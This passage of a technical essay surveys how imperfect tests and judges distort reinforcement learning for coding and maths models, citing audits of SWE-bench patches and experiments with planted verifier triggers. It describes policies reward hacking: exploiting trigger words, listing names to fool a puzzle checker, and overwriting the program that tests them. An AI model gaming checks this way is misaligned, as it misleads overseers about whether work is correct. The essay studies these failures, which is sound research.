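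The groups are less clear-cut than they look in the table, because a policy's results on the same task vary between attempts. A task that the old policy passes half the time can move from one cell to another by luck. Running the old policy twice shows how much movement to expect without any training, and with many attempts at each task, we can compare pass rates instead of single verdicts. Among tasks that passed both times, luck would on average produce as many gains as losses, so it is unlikely to explain a net loss of 22.

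Paired attempts can also reveal harm that averages hide. Ma and colleagues give the example of warfarin, which can lower most patients' risk of stroke but cause fatal bleeding in a few. By their definition, an individual surrogate paradox occurs when the share of people a treatment harms exceeds the share whose surrogate gets worse plus the share for whom a better surrogate is itself harmful.

In training, the last share is zero, because a verdict doesn't change the program. In the table, 16 tasks (4%) went from pass to fail. At least 30 tasks (7.5%) went from correct to wrong, of which 22 passed both times and 8 stopped passing. The table therefore shows the individual paradox, though a developer should first subtract the losses that appear when the old policy runs twice. A trial can usually only put limits on the number of people harmed, but a developer can count the losses by labelling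 both attempts at each task.

### When nobody has labelled the new attempts

Without labels, it is impossible to tell from the training record whether correctness has fallen. Moya and colleagues prove this by comparing a situation in which every passing attempt is correct with one in which some are wrong. The verdicts are the same in both, so the rewards, updates and attempts follow the same pattern. Any alarm based on that record would go off equally often in both situations. The proof assumes that the monitor has no other source of information about correctness, such as a second set of tests or a reader who knows what the program should do.

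In medicine, a new trial often measures only the surrogate, so statisticians have tried to use earlier trials to estimate how likely the paradox is. Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025), in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, start from one completed study that measured both surrogate and outcome. Because the relationship between the two may be different in the new study, they generate many relationships that differ from the old one to a limited degree. They then combine each with the new study's surrogate readings to calculate what the treatment would do to the outcome.

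The resilience probability is the share of these calculations in which the treatment does harm, so a higher value is worse, despite the name. Hsiao and colleagues also define a resilience bound, which is negative when the paradox is possible, and a resilience set, which contains the relationships for which the bound stays above a chosen threshold.

It is hard to decide how far the relationship might shift. A researcher with one earlier study has to choose the amount. *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (Hsiao and Parast, 2026) estimates it from the variation among several completed studies and applies the method to schizophrenia trials.

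Suppose a developer using a pass/fail check labelled attempts before training and found that 86.4% of passing attempts were correct (the check's precision). The developer now sees only that the pass rate has risen from 44% to 65.75%. If 3.6% of failing attempts are correct both before and after training, overall correctness has fallen only if precision is now below 59%. A rough model treats the new precision as normally distributed around the old one. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the probability that overall correctness has fallen is 0.3%, and with 20 points it is about 9%.

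The result depends heavily on the standard deviation, which the developer would have to estimate from earlier runs with labelled attempts. If the policies in those runs never found a new way to fool the check, precision would have varied little, and the estimate would be small and give almost no warning of a run like the one in the example, where precision fell to 50.6%.

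## How often code that passes its tests is wrong

Researchers have measured how often passing code is wrong by checking the passing attempts in many fixed sets of programs a second time. The share they found to be wrong ranges from under 1% to over 50%, largely because they examined different attempts and counted different things as errors.

### Early evidence

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, extended the tests of HumanEval from about 10 per problem to 764. Each problem has a reference solution, so their tool, EvalPlus, could generate inputs automatically and compare each program's output with the reference's. Across 26 models, the largest drop in pass rate was 19% to 29%, depending on how many attempts a model had at each problem. One ChatGPT program was supposed to return the shared elements of two lists in sorted order. It sorted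 them but then converted the result to a set, which does not preserve order. The original tests missed the mistake. Two open models that had trailed ChatGPT on the original tests beat it on the new ones.

Extra tests can also be wrong. For MBPP, another collection of short problems, Gupta and Joshi report that the original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that extended tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of those programs were wrong.

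The problem is older than language models. Automated program repair searches for patches that make a failing test suite pass. Researchers in the field call a patch "plausible" if it passes and "correct" only if it does what the software should do. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) traces this distinction through more than a decade of studies. In 2015, Qi and colleagues re-ran the published patches of early repair systems. Some passed their tests but broke other functions, and others failed the intended tests once the researchers ran them properly. One set-up had used a patched PHP interpreter to help check the results of its own tests.

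The same year, Smith and colleagues used one set of tests to guide the search for patches and a separate set to evaluate the results. Patches often overfitted the first set, including some written by novice programmers. Using stronger tests during the search improved results on the second set. Long and Rinard then found that, in the search spaces of two repair systems, wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. When a system stopped at an early patch that passed, searching a larger space led to fewer correct repairs.

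### How many tasks accept a wrong patch

Rajan had language models write cheating patches for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. He counted a task as hackable if a patch passed its tests but behaved differently from the reference fix on at least one input. With patches from Claude Sonnet 4, 11 tasks (22.4%) were hackable. With patches from the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, an average of 57.8% were hackable over three runs, and 35 tasks were hackable in at least one run.

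Both attackers were shown the beginning of the reference fix, which a policy in training would not see. Without it, Sonnet 5.5's rate fell to 32.0%, and 31% of its passing patches were the reference fix itself, either because the model had memorized it or because fixing the bug is sometimes the shortest way to pass a test. Counting every passing patch from an attacker as a hack would therefore overstate the number of hacks.

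The definition of hackable is also broad, since it includes patches that differ from the reference only on inputs that don't matter in practice. If we count only differences on inputs that the issue mentions, the rates are 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5.

### How many passing attempts are wrong

Rajan audited 873 patches from the training data of the coding agent SWE-agent-LM-32B, whose developers had kept only attempts that passed. The audit took one patch per task and excluded any identical to the reference. Of the 873 patches, 60.7% behaved differently from the reference on some input, and 19.4% (169 patches) did so on a case that the issue describes. A language model reviewed those 169 and judged 60 to be wrong fixes, 91 harmless and 18 unclear.

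An estimated 60 of the 873 patches, or 6.9%, are therefore wrong. A second model's review flagged 56 of those 60 and 32 others, so the estimate is 6.4% counting only patches flagged by both reviews and 10.5% counting patches flagged by either. The same procedure found 5.4% wrong in the training data of a second agent, R2EGym-32B, and a similar procedure found 2.3% wrong in a sample of Nvidia's Open-SWE-Traces.

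Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined three agents' patches that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files changed by the original pull request, the proposal through which a developer submitted the change to the project. When the researchers ran all of the project's tests, 7.8% of the patches failed. They then used a language model to write tests that would expose differences between a patch and the reference solution, and 29.6% of the patches behaved differently. They read 77 of those and judged 28.6% of them certainly wrong. They estimate that about 11% of all passing patches are wrong.

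*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests before looking at any agent's work. The researchers had GPT-5 write tests for the code around each reference fix, then write subtly wrong patches that still passed, and then write more tests to catch those patches. The new suites rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches from 30 leading agents, or 19.8%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. The researchers also inspected the suites by hand and corrected the 53, out of 500, that required incidental details of the reference fix. If we ignore every rejection on those 53 tasks, the rejected share is still 15.2%.

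In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote tests for individual attempts. Their auditing agent lists the task's requirements, looks for any that the attempt may violate, and writes a test for each suspected fault. A test counts only if the reference solution passes it and the attempt fails it. A second agent then checks the task description to confirm that the task requires the tested behaviour. If the description only implies a requirement and most models overlook it, the audit treats this as a flaw in the description and does not count the attempt as wrong.

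This procedure refuted 1,545 of 4,487 passing attempts (34.4%) across five benchmarks. The rate was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified and 43.5% on DeepSWE, whose tasks and tests were written from scratch to avoid the weaknesses of inherited tests. DeepSWE accounted for four-fifths of the refuted attempts, so the overall rate mostly reflects that benchmark.

### Half the tasks, 5% of the attempts

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and the tests for 50 of them accept some wrong patches. On each of those 50 tasks, one passing attempt in ten is wrong, while every passing attempt on the other 50 is correct. With 20 passing attempts per task, 100 of the 2,000 passes are wrong, which is only 5% even though half of the tasks have faulty tests.

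The number of faulty tasks an auditor finds also depends on how thoroughly the auditor looks. If 50 tasks are faulty and 10% of the passing attempts on each are wrong, an auditor who examines one passing attempt per task will find a wrong one on about 5 tasks. With 20 passing attempts per task, the chance of seeing at least one wrong attempt on a faulty task is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, so the auditor will find about 44 of the faulty tasks. Searching directly for wrong patches that pass might find all 50.

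Real audits show the same gap between the share of patches and the share of tasks affected. Yu and colleagues rejected 19.8% of passing patches, and 50.2% of tasks had at least one rejected patch. Rajan's attacker got past the tests on 9 of 112 DeepSWE tasks (8%). Rajan also checked 1,344 passing patches by leading models on 103 DeepSWE tasks and confirmed only 12 (0.9%) as wrong.

### Differences and errors

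Rajan's 0.9% is far below the 43.5% that Yao and colleagues found on the same benchmark. The two audits used different versions of DeepSWE and different models' attempts, and Rajan left out tasks whose tests were already known to need repair. But 542 of Rajan's 1,344 patches, or 40%, differed from the reference on a requirement that the task states. That is close to Yao and colleagues' figure, so most of the gap seems to come from how the two audits decided which differences were errors.

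Yao and colleagues consider one confirmed test enough to refute an attempt. Rajan counted a patch as wrong only if two models flagged it as wrong and a stricter review agreed. Of the 47 patches that both models flagged, the stricter review confirmed 12 as wrong, classified 20 as harmless and left 15 undecided. Rajan describes the result as a lower bound. Both audits rely on language models for these decisions, so neither establishes how often DeepSWE passes are wrong.

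Yao and colleagues' own results depend heavily on the rules of the audit. In a version that took less work, they reused tests written for one attempt on other attempts at the same task, without reviewing each new failure. On the three benchmarks where they tried this, the share of passes they refuted rose from 43% to 64%. They attribute the disagreement mainly to requirements that the task descriptions left unclear.

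People can also disagree about whether a patch is wrong. In one Django task, the reference fix converts a database password to text before passing it to another program, but 25 patches that pass the tests do not. Yu and colleagues count those patches as wrong because they fail on a numeric password. That judgment depends on whether the task's author expected numeric passwords.

The best available evidence of which patches a project would accept comes from its maintainers. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, 265 of which had passed the tests, and 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers were not told who had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR adjusted the AI results to account for this. After this adjustment,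 about half of the AI patches that passed the tests would still not have been merged.

That half includes patches that failed to solve the issue or broke other code, but also others that the maintainers rejected for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, so it is not an error rate. Human contributors usually revise their work after feedback, but the models had no chance to. In an earlier comparison, METR staff had reviewed one model's work on 18 tasks that involved much larger changes.

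### Tests that reject correct work

Tests from pull requests can also be too strict. As OpenAI explains, developers write them to check one particular change, so they may reject other valid solutions.

Estimates of how often tests reject correct code also vary. Epoch AI estimated that 5% to 10% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified are flawed in some way. METR's maintainers looked at failing patches for 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had rejected valid work. But OpenAI audited 138 hard tasks and, according to Rajan, found that at least 82 of them (59.4%), or 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. The rate among hard tasks is high partly because tests that reject correct work make a task look hard.

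Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, found the same pattern in SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks. They had two language models examine every condition that the tests impose on a new fix. When either model suspected that a condition was unfair, coding agents wrote alternative fixes that followed the issue but differed from the reference fix on that point. The researchers recorded an error only if the tests rejected such a fix, and they found errors in 1,091 of 2,001 tasks (55%).

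One of these tasks is to add a warning that a feature will be removed. The issue doesn't specify the wording, but the tests require the original developers' exact sentence. In a sample of 512 tasks, 74% of those that a small model never solved in eight attempts had tests that reject correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. When the researchers repaired tasks by stating the missing requirement, the model passed on average two more of its eight attempts. To check the verdicts, two of the researchers judged 45 suspect conditions without seeing the results, and both agreed that 33 were not determined by either the issue or the code.

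The SWE-Gym tests also pass incorrect patches. Of 1,854 distinct passing patches, 26.1% broke something that had worked before, and the audit was inconclusive about whether another 37.3% were correct. These figures count each distinct patch once, however often the model produced it, so the share of wrong attempts could be higher or lower.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired 391 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, and removed another 89. The work took 23 engineers 404 hours. When an engineer rewrote a task's instructions, a second engineer who had not seen the original task or its solution had to solve it from the new text and pass the tests.

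Of the 480 defective tasks, 403 had defects that can make correct solutions fail. The tests required something the instructions did not mention in 141 tasks and contradicted the instructions in 15, and the grading set-up was at fault in 247. Many of the changes to grading were small, such as running only the relevant tests instead of all the project's tests, so the 66% of tasks that needed work is not the share that gave wrong verdicts.

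Insufficient tests were the main defect in only 34 tasks. The engineers wrote no new tests for these and removed all but one. Rajan then tried to get wrong patches past the tests on a sample of 100 tasks from the repaired benchmark, and still succeeded on 23.

### The same tests with different attempts

The error rate depends on both the test suite and whatever produces the attempts. Rajan ran two attackers against the same 49 suites, and the stronger one got past more than twice as many as the weaker one.

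The share of passes that are wrong also depends on how often the policy is right. We can see this by calculating false positive rates from Yao and colleagues' counts, assuming that every failing attempt is wrong:

| Benchmark | Attempts | Passed | Passed but refuted | Share of passes refuted | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 1,000 | 805 | 61 | 7.6% | 24% |
| SkillsBench | 85 | 55 | 10 | 18.2% | 25% |
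| SWE-bench Pro | 1,462 | 751 | 219 | 29.2% | 24% |
| DeepSWE | 6,236 | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% | 27% |
| SWE-Marathon | 79 | 28 | 15 | 53.6% | 23% |

The share of passing attempts found to be wrong varies sevenfold across benchmarks, but on each one about a quarter of wrong attempts pass. The gap between 7.6% and 43.5% mainly reflects how often the models succeeded, so it doesn't show that DeepSWE has much weaker tests. The estimate of a quarter counts every failing attempt as wrong. Some are correct, so the true false positive rate is higher on benchmarks whose tests reject a lot of correct work.

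False positive rates can change too, as Iyengar found with unit tests. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that works without a reference answer. It accepted 32% of the wrong answers from a weak model and 83% of those from a stronger one.

In the example with 100 tasks, an audit of ordinary attempts before training would find that 5% of passes are wrong. Suppose training then teaches the policy to submit the wrong patch every time on the 50 tasks with faulty tests. If each task still gets the same number of passes, half of all passes are now wrong, even though the tests haven't changed. The audit would not have revealed this risk, but a strong attacker could have found the faulty tests before training began.

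## Errors a policy can learn to trigger

An audit of existing attempts shows how often a check is wrong, but the effect on training depends on what triggers the errors. Suppose the task is to remove duplicate addresses from a mailing list. If a sandbox fault passes one in ten wrong programs regardless of their content, the error is random, and every wrong program has the same chance of passing on each attempt. A program that wrongly sorts the list alphabetically passes every time if the test lists happen to be sorted already. This error is fixed, but it helps the policy only on tasks with such lists. If the check passes any program that prints "all tests passed", the error is exploitable, because the policy can learn to print those words on every task.

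Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call an error random if it depends only on whether the attempt is correct, and systematic if it depends on anything else about the task or the attempt. Fixed and exploitable errors are both systematic. Gupta and Joshi count a systematic false positive as exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it, so the same flaw can ruin one policy without harming another.

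### Random errors

Rad and colleagues worked out how random errors affect training. They start from the gap in average advantage between correct and wrong attempts, which is J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. We can convert this gap into a speed of learning for a single task and a policy with one adjustable score z. The share of correct attempts is c = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which rises with z.

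A policy-gradient update moves z by each attempt's advantage times the slope of the log of its probability. The slope is 1 − c for a correct attempt and −c for a wrong one. A share c of the attempts are correct and a share 1 − c are wrong, so the average push on z is

c(1 − c) × (average advantage of correct attempts − average advantage of wrong ones) = c(1 − c) × J/σ

A small change in z changes c by c(1 − c) times as much. Writing η for the step size, we get

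rate of change of c = η × (J/σ) × c²(1 − c)²

Everything on the right except J is positive, so correctness rises towards 100% if J is positive, drifts if J is zero, and falls towards zero if J is negative. The size of J affects the speed. When 40% of attempts are correct, a policy trained with a check that rejects a quarter of correct attempts and accepts a quarter of incorrect ones (J = 0.5) learns about half as fast as it would with a perfect check. Rad and colleagues summarise this as "rate, not fate", meaning that noise slows learning but doesn't change where it ends, as long as J is positive.

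They tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and flipping the verdicts at random. The policy solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training. After 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs for each setting, it solved the following shares:

| J | Wrong attempts that pass | Correct attempts that fail | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
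| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of learning matches the sign of J. False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J of 0.3, and the difference in σ may explain why. If the policy is correct 12.8% of the time and the check passes 70% of wrong attempts, about 74% of attempts pass and σ is 0.44. If the check instead fails 70% of correct attempts, about 4% pass and σ is 0.19, so the equation predicts learning more than twice as fast as in the first case. This estimate is rough because problems vary in difficulty.

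The collapse at J = −0.1 is far larger than one would expect from such a small negative value. Rad and colleagues point out that a worsening policy may write longer answers, and that their software gives zero reward to any answer over the length limit. This adds false negatives and lowers J further.

The prediction about the endpoint is untested, because every noisy run was still behind the clean one when training stopped. It also assumes that nothing holds the policy near its starting point. With a penalty for drifting away, correctness in the equations settles at a level that depends on J, so noise lowers final correctness as well as slowing learning. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by El Mansouri and colleagues that used such a penalty and a fixed training budget. In that study, random flips lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending largely on the model.

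### How much noise training tolerates

*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reported that a model can learn from very noisy rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, when the team reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which gives a J of 0.2, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with accurate rewards. At 50%, where J is zero, it learned nothing, as the theory predicts. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed only 30% of the rewards, although J was still 0.4 and the theory predicts slow learning at worst.

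One explanation is that the Qwen model depended less on accurate rewards. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that models tolerate bad rewards on tasks they are already good at. Qwen2.5-7B still did well on mathematics when the rewards were unrelated to correctness, whereas Llama-3.1-8B did not improve meaningfully. Both models improved on some logic tasks that suited them, even with random rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) likewise notes that methods based on noisy or random rewards work on Qwen2.5 but not on Llama or OLMo, another family of open models.

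The Qwen models may also have seen MATH-500 before. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a relative of the model that Lv and colleagues trained, could complete 54.6% of the benchmark's problems word for word from the first 60% of the text, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete 3.8%. Random rewards raised the Qwen model's score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for accurate rewards. Random rewards have a J of zero, so they cannot have taught the model any mathematics. Researchers still dispute whether memory, the model's prior strength or a side effect of the training algorithm explains the gain. Whatever the explanation, a Qwen model's score on MATH-500 is weak evidence that training tolerates noise.

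Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, studied programming rather than mathematics. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and evaluated it on 90 others with the true tests. During training, they grouped attempts by problem and inverted every test result in some groups. With 15% of groups inverted, the policy's best first-attempt solve rate was 81.6%, compared with 81.4% in clean training. With 40% inverted, it fell to 75.6%. Late in training, the average reward was within 1 point of the clean run with up to 20% of groups inverted, and about 2 points below it at 30%.

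With 90 problems, the estimates are very uncertain. At 20% noise, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Some of the improvement may also have come from formatting, because the trainer penalised answers without a code block and the noise did not affect that penalty.

Inverting a whole group is also an unusually mild kind of noise. It reverses the sign of every advantage in the group, so an update occasionally points the wrong way, but the average update keeps its direction. With 15% of groups inverted, the average update is 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7 times the clean one. When Plesner and colleagues instead flipped the results of individual attempts or tests at a rate of 10%, the best reward fell by 3 to 5 points, compared with 1 point or less when they inverted whole groups at the same rate. Most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs, but they suggest that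 even for random errors, the error rates alone don't determine how much the reward falls.

In all of these controlled runs, Plesner and colleagues redrew the errors each time the policy encountered a problem. They acknowledge that the runs therefore provide no evidence about a check with persistent blind spots.

### Fixed errors

A wrong answer key is a simple source of fixed errors, because the checker always passes one particular wrong answer to the question and fails every correct one. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Zhu and Kang replaced correct keys with a model's own wrong answers. Replacing 10% of the keys lowered the average score across five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points, and replacing all of them lowered it by 9.8 points.

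When a question has a wrong answer key, J is negative, so training should make the policy worse at that question. But passing it takes one specific wrong answer, which doesn't help on the next question. This is probably why the damage grew gradually with the number of wrong keys instead of spreading through the whole policy. Weak unit tests also mostly make fixed errors. Whether a policy can exploit them depends on whether the same kind of wrong program passes on many tasks.

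### Planting an exploitable error

Egashira and colleagues studied exploitable errors by deliberately putting them into the automated check. They trained models to add and subtract decimals, in problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A computer can work out the exact answer, so the researchers knew whether every attempt was correct, even when the check was faulty. New problems are easy to generate, so the policy never saw the same one twice and could not memorise answers.

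The two main models were Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B. Both started with about 20% of attempts correct and reached about 90% when they trained on an accurate check. The algorithm was DAPO, a variant of GRPO, with four attempts at each of 64 problems per step for 500 steps. Egashira and colleagues then altered the check in various ways and measured accuracy on 500 new problems after training:

| How the check was altered | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
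|---|---|---|
| No alteration | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Fails correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Passes wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Passes any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random false positives did fairly little harm, even at a rate of 50%. Systematic false negatives mainly delayed learning, because the policy could drop the format that the check rejected. In an extreme case, the check rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic.

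The false positives that depended on a pattern were much worse. When the check tolerated errors of up to 10%, the policy learned to give approximate answers, and by about step 50 nearly all of its wrong answers passed. That left almost no training signal, so the policy stopped improving before it learned to calculate exactly. The same happened with "Certainly". The policy put the word at the start of an otherwise sensible solution and received full reward, so it stopped improving.

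With "python", accuracy collapsed. The policy wrote Python code, which it could not run, and made up the output, rather than just adding the word to a normal solution. Training reinforced this habit along with the word. In one example, the policy gave −33.054 when the answer was 79.637.

These results were stable across three random seeds and two other training algorithms, and the larger OLMo3-32B behaved similarly. The experiment gives unusually clean evidence of what happens when checks contain such triggers, but it doesn't measure how often real checks contain them, because the task is simple and the errors are artificial.

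### Which triggers do damage

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference between "Certainly" and "python" with a measure they call conditional advantage. It is the average advantage of all attempts that contain a trigger, computed from their true correctness instead of the faulty verdict. If half of the attempts in every group are correct, a correct attempt has an advantage of +1 and a wrong one −1. The trigger's conditional advantage is then 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4 if 70% of the attempts containing it are correct, and −0.4 if only 30% are. A positive value means that the trigger tends to appear in correct attempts.

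They then looked for three-word phrases that OLMo3-7B already used in 5% to 15% of its attempts. They chose about 60, and for each one trained a separate policy with a check that accepted any answer containing the phrase. Four of the runs illustrate the pattern:

| Phrase | Attempts containing it at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
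| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage usually led to a plateau, whether they were common or rare. The phrase "Add the first" occurs naturally in correct solutions, so the policy used it more often as it improved, until every attempt passed and learning stopped.

Phrases with a negative conditional advantage did great harm if they were common and almost none if they were rare. With "reason step by", which appears in the instructions, the policy learned to repeat the instructions endlessly without answering. "Let me verify" was about as bad a sign of correctness but half as common, and it faded away. One likely reason is that rarer phrases face more competition from correct solutions. With four attempts per problem, a phrase that appears in 5.9% of attempts turns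 up in about a fifth of groups, while one that appears in 12.8% turns up in about two-fifths. In groups without the phrase, the check is accurate and rewards correct solutions, which mostly lack the phrase.

The trigger's reliability also matters. When "python" earned a pass only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. Qwen's accuracy fell at first, then began to recover after about step 100. When the trigger worked half the time, neither policy exploited it and training was close to normal. Egashira and colleagues don't say why, but a possible reason is that a wrong answer with this trigger passes only half the time, while a correct answer always passes. Relying on the trigger would therefore earn less reward on average once the policy can solve most problems without it.

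### Why the starting error rate was no guide

At the start of training, about 84% of attempts were wrong and only 12.8% contained the phrase "reason step by", so the check that wrongly passed answers containing this phrase had a false positive rate of at most about 15%. It never failed a correct answer, so its J was at least about 0.85, yet training with it ended at 2% accuracy. Training with a check that passed half of all wrong answers at random ended at 87.4% accuracy, even though that check's J was only 0.5.

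The tolerance experiment gives an even more direct comparison. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of the check that accepted answers near the right one, so that the wrong answers it accepted were either all slightly too high or all slightly too low. The old check would also have accepted every one of these wrong answers, so the new check started with a lower false positive rate. Yet it produced worse policies, particularly for OLMo, probably because it rewarded the policy for consistently overestimating or underestimating.

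Measuring J later in training would not have given a clear warning of collapse either. In the runs with trigger words, every correct answer passed, so J could fall to zero but not below it. If errors had depended only on correctness, accuracy could have stalled but not fallen. Accuracy fell because the check reinforced wrong answers with the trigger as strongly as correct ones, and the habit that came with the trigger displaced the correct reasoning.

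Error rates are of some use in choosing a check. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison by Yan and colleagues in which judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made a policy worse than it was before training, while judges with 92% or more improved it. But when judges have similar accuracy, the outcome can depend on whether the policy finds a trigger, which depends on the policy. Egashira and colleagues also used the check that accepted "python" to train a model that had already learned to follow instructions. This model never wrote the word, so training went as well as it would have with an accurate check.

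### Errors that nobody planted

Gupta and Joshi describe work by Zhao and colleagues, who found that some language-model judges approve a response consisting of only a colon, or of a stock opening with no solution after it. Llama-3-70B approved such responses 80.6% of the time on average, and GPT-4o 14.6% of the time. When the researchers trained a policy on a judge with this weakness, 94% of its outputs came to consist only of the words "Thought Process:".

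Whether a policy finds such a weakness depends partly on chance. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, Li and colleagues ran the same training ten times on mathematics problems, changing only the random seed. Five of the runs collapsed, mostly because the policy learned within about 170 steps to submit empty answers. A single successful run is therefore poor evidence that a judge is safe to train on.

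Plesner and colleagues saw a less extreme decline. They replaced the unit tests with a judge that read each program and predicted which tests it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's reward on the true tests peaked at 0.871, close to the 0.900 reached with clean training. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the reward from the judge kept rising. Both judges recognised more than 90% of correct results, but the smaller one accepted more wrong ones. The researchers did not establish whether the policy had found a particular trick.

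Checks that consist of ordinary code can also have exploitable errors. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) used logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains, their cars and the direction each train travels. The task is to find a rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The check applies the proposed rule to the listed trains and passes it if it gives the correct direction for every train. A policy can pass this check by listing the trains' directions ("train 0 goes east, train 3 goes east") instead of finding a rule.

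To detect answers that list names instead of stating a rule, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and cars and ran each answer again. Only a real rule, such as one about red cars, still works after the renaming. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, one on the original check and one on the check with new names, and scored both copies on both checks.

In the first run, the two scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the score on the original check kept climbing while the score on the stricter one levelled off. By step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. In the second run, the gap stayed close to zero throughout. Each condition had only one run, but the runs differed only in the check, so the original check is the likely cause of the shortcut.

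False positives were possible from the start, but the policy produced so few in the first 250 steps that an audit of its attempts would have found almost no sign of trouble.

Whether a policy finds a way to cheat can also depend on its behavior before reinforcement learning. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues in which models could overwrite the program that tested them. Two of eight models learned to do so during reinforcement learning, and their true performance levelled off. The researchers then trained six models on worked examples before reinforcement learning, and 1.2% of the examples contained this kind of cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed.

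### More training and stronger policies

The idea that too much training on an imperfect reward can backfire is older than RLVR. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) studied it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, when most developers trained language models on learned reward models that imitated human preferences. Overoptimization means the policy keeps gaining reward after the reward stops tracking what the designer wanted. DeepSeek-AI avoided learned reward models for this reason, but Helff and colleagues' result shows that a fixed check can fail in the same way when it tests only part of what the designer wanted.

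Whether a flaw matters depends partly on how long the policy is trained. Mahmoud and colleagues, whose policy learned to satisfy a lenient judge of medical answers, also tested it on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. Its score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, although the training reward was still rising. With the stronger judge, the score improved until the end of training. When they repeated the lenient-judge run using larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share of wrongly awarded credit grew by about the same amount.

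Other weaknesses take longer to surface. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that gave judges eight artificial biases. Policies found six of the eight, and tended to take longer when the bias had less to do with the task. The fastest discovery took 68 steps and the slowest took 478, so a run of 60 steps would have made all eight biases look harmless.

Helff and colleagues found a similar pattern in finished models. In 1,000 puzzles, OLMo-3 32B never took the shortcut of listing trains, while OLMo-3.1 32B, which had gone through more reinforcement learning, took it 13 times. GPT-5 mini never took it at its lowest reasoning setting, but took it 32 times at the medium setting and more than 80 times at the highest. Across all models, 40 shortcuts occurred in the easier half of the puzzles and 458 in the harder half. More capable models don't always take more shortcuts, however. GPT-5 took four, while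 the much weaker GPT-5 nano took 368. The models that take shortcuts most often seem to be those that can find one but cannot solve the puzzle.

A check's errors can increase even if the policy never learns to trigger them, because stronger models make mistakes that are harder to detect. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that accepted 32% of a weak model's wrong answers and 83% of a stronger model's. If it accepted 95% of correct answers from both, J would be 0.63 for the weak model and 0.12 for the stronger one. By Rad and colleagues' equation, a policy would still improve at a J of 0.12, but far more slowly than at 0.63. The verifier was also less reliable on harder problems, rejecting 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter and 0.6% to the easiest. These figures come from separate models rather than a single policy followed through training, so they suggest only the direction in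 which a check's errors will change.

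## Training on weak tests compared with training on strengthened tests

Experiments with planted errors show what a faulty check can do to training, but not what the ordinary faults in real test suites do. Researchers can measure this by training two copies of a model on the same tasks with the same amount of computing, changing only the tests that decide the reward. Two studies made this comparison in 2026. Strengthening the tests made almost no measurable difference to accuracy on new tasks for small models writing short programs, but it made a clear difference for a coding agent working on real repositories.

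### Small models on short programs

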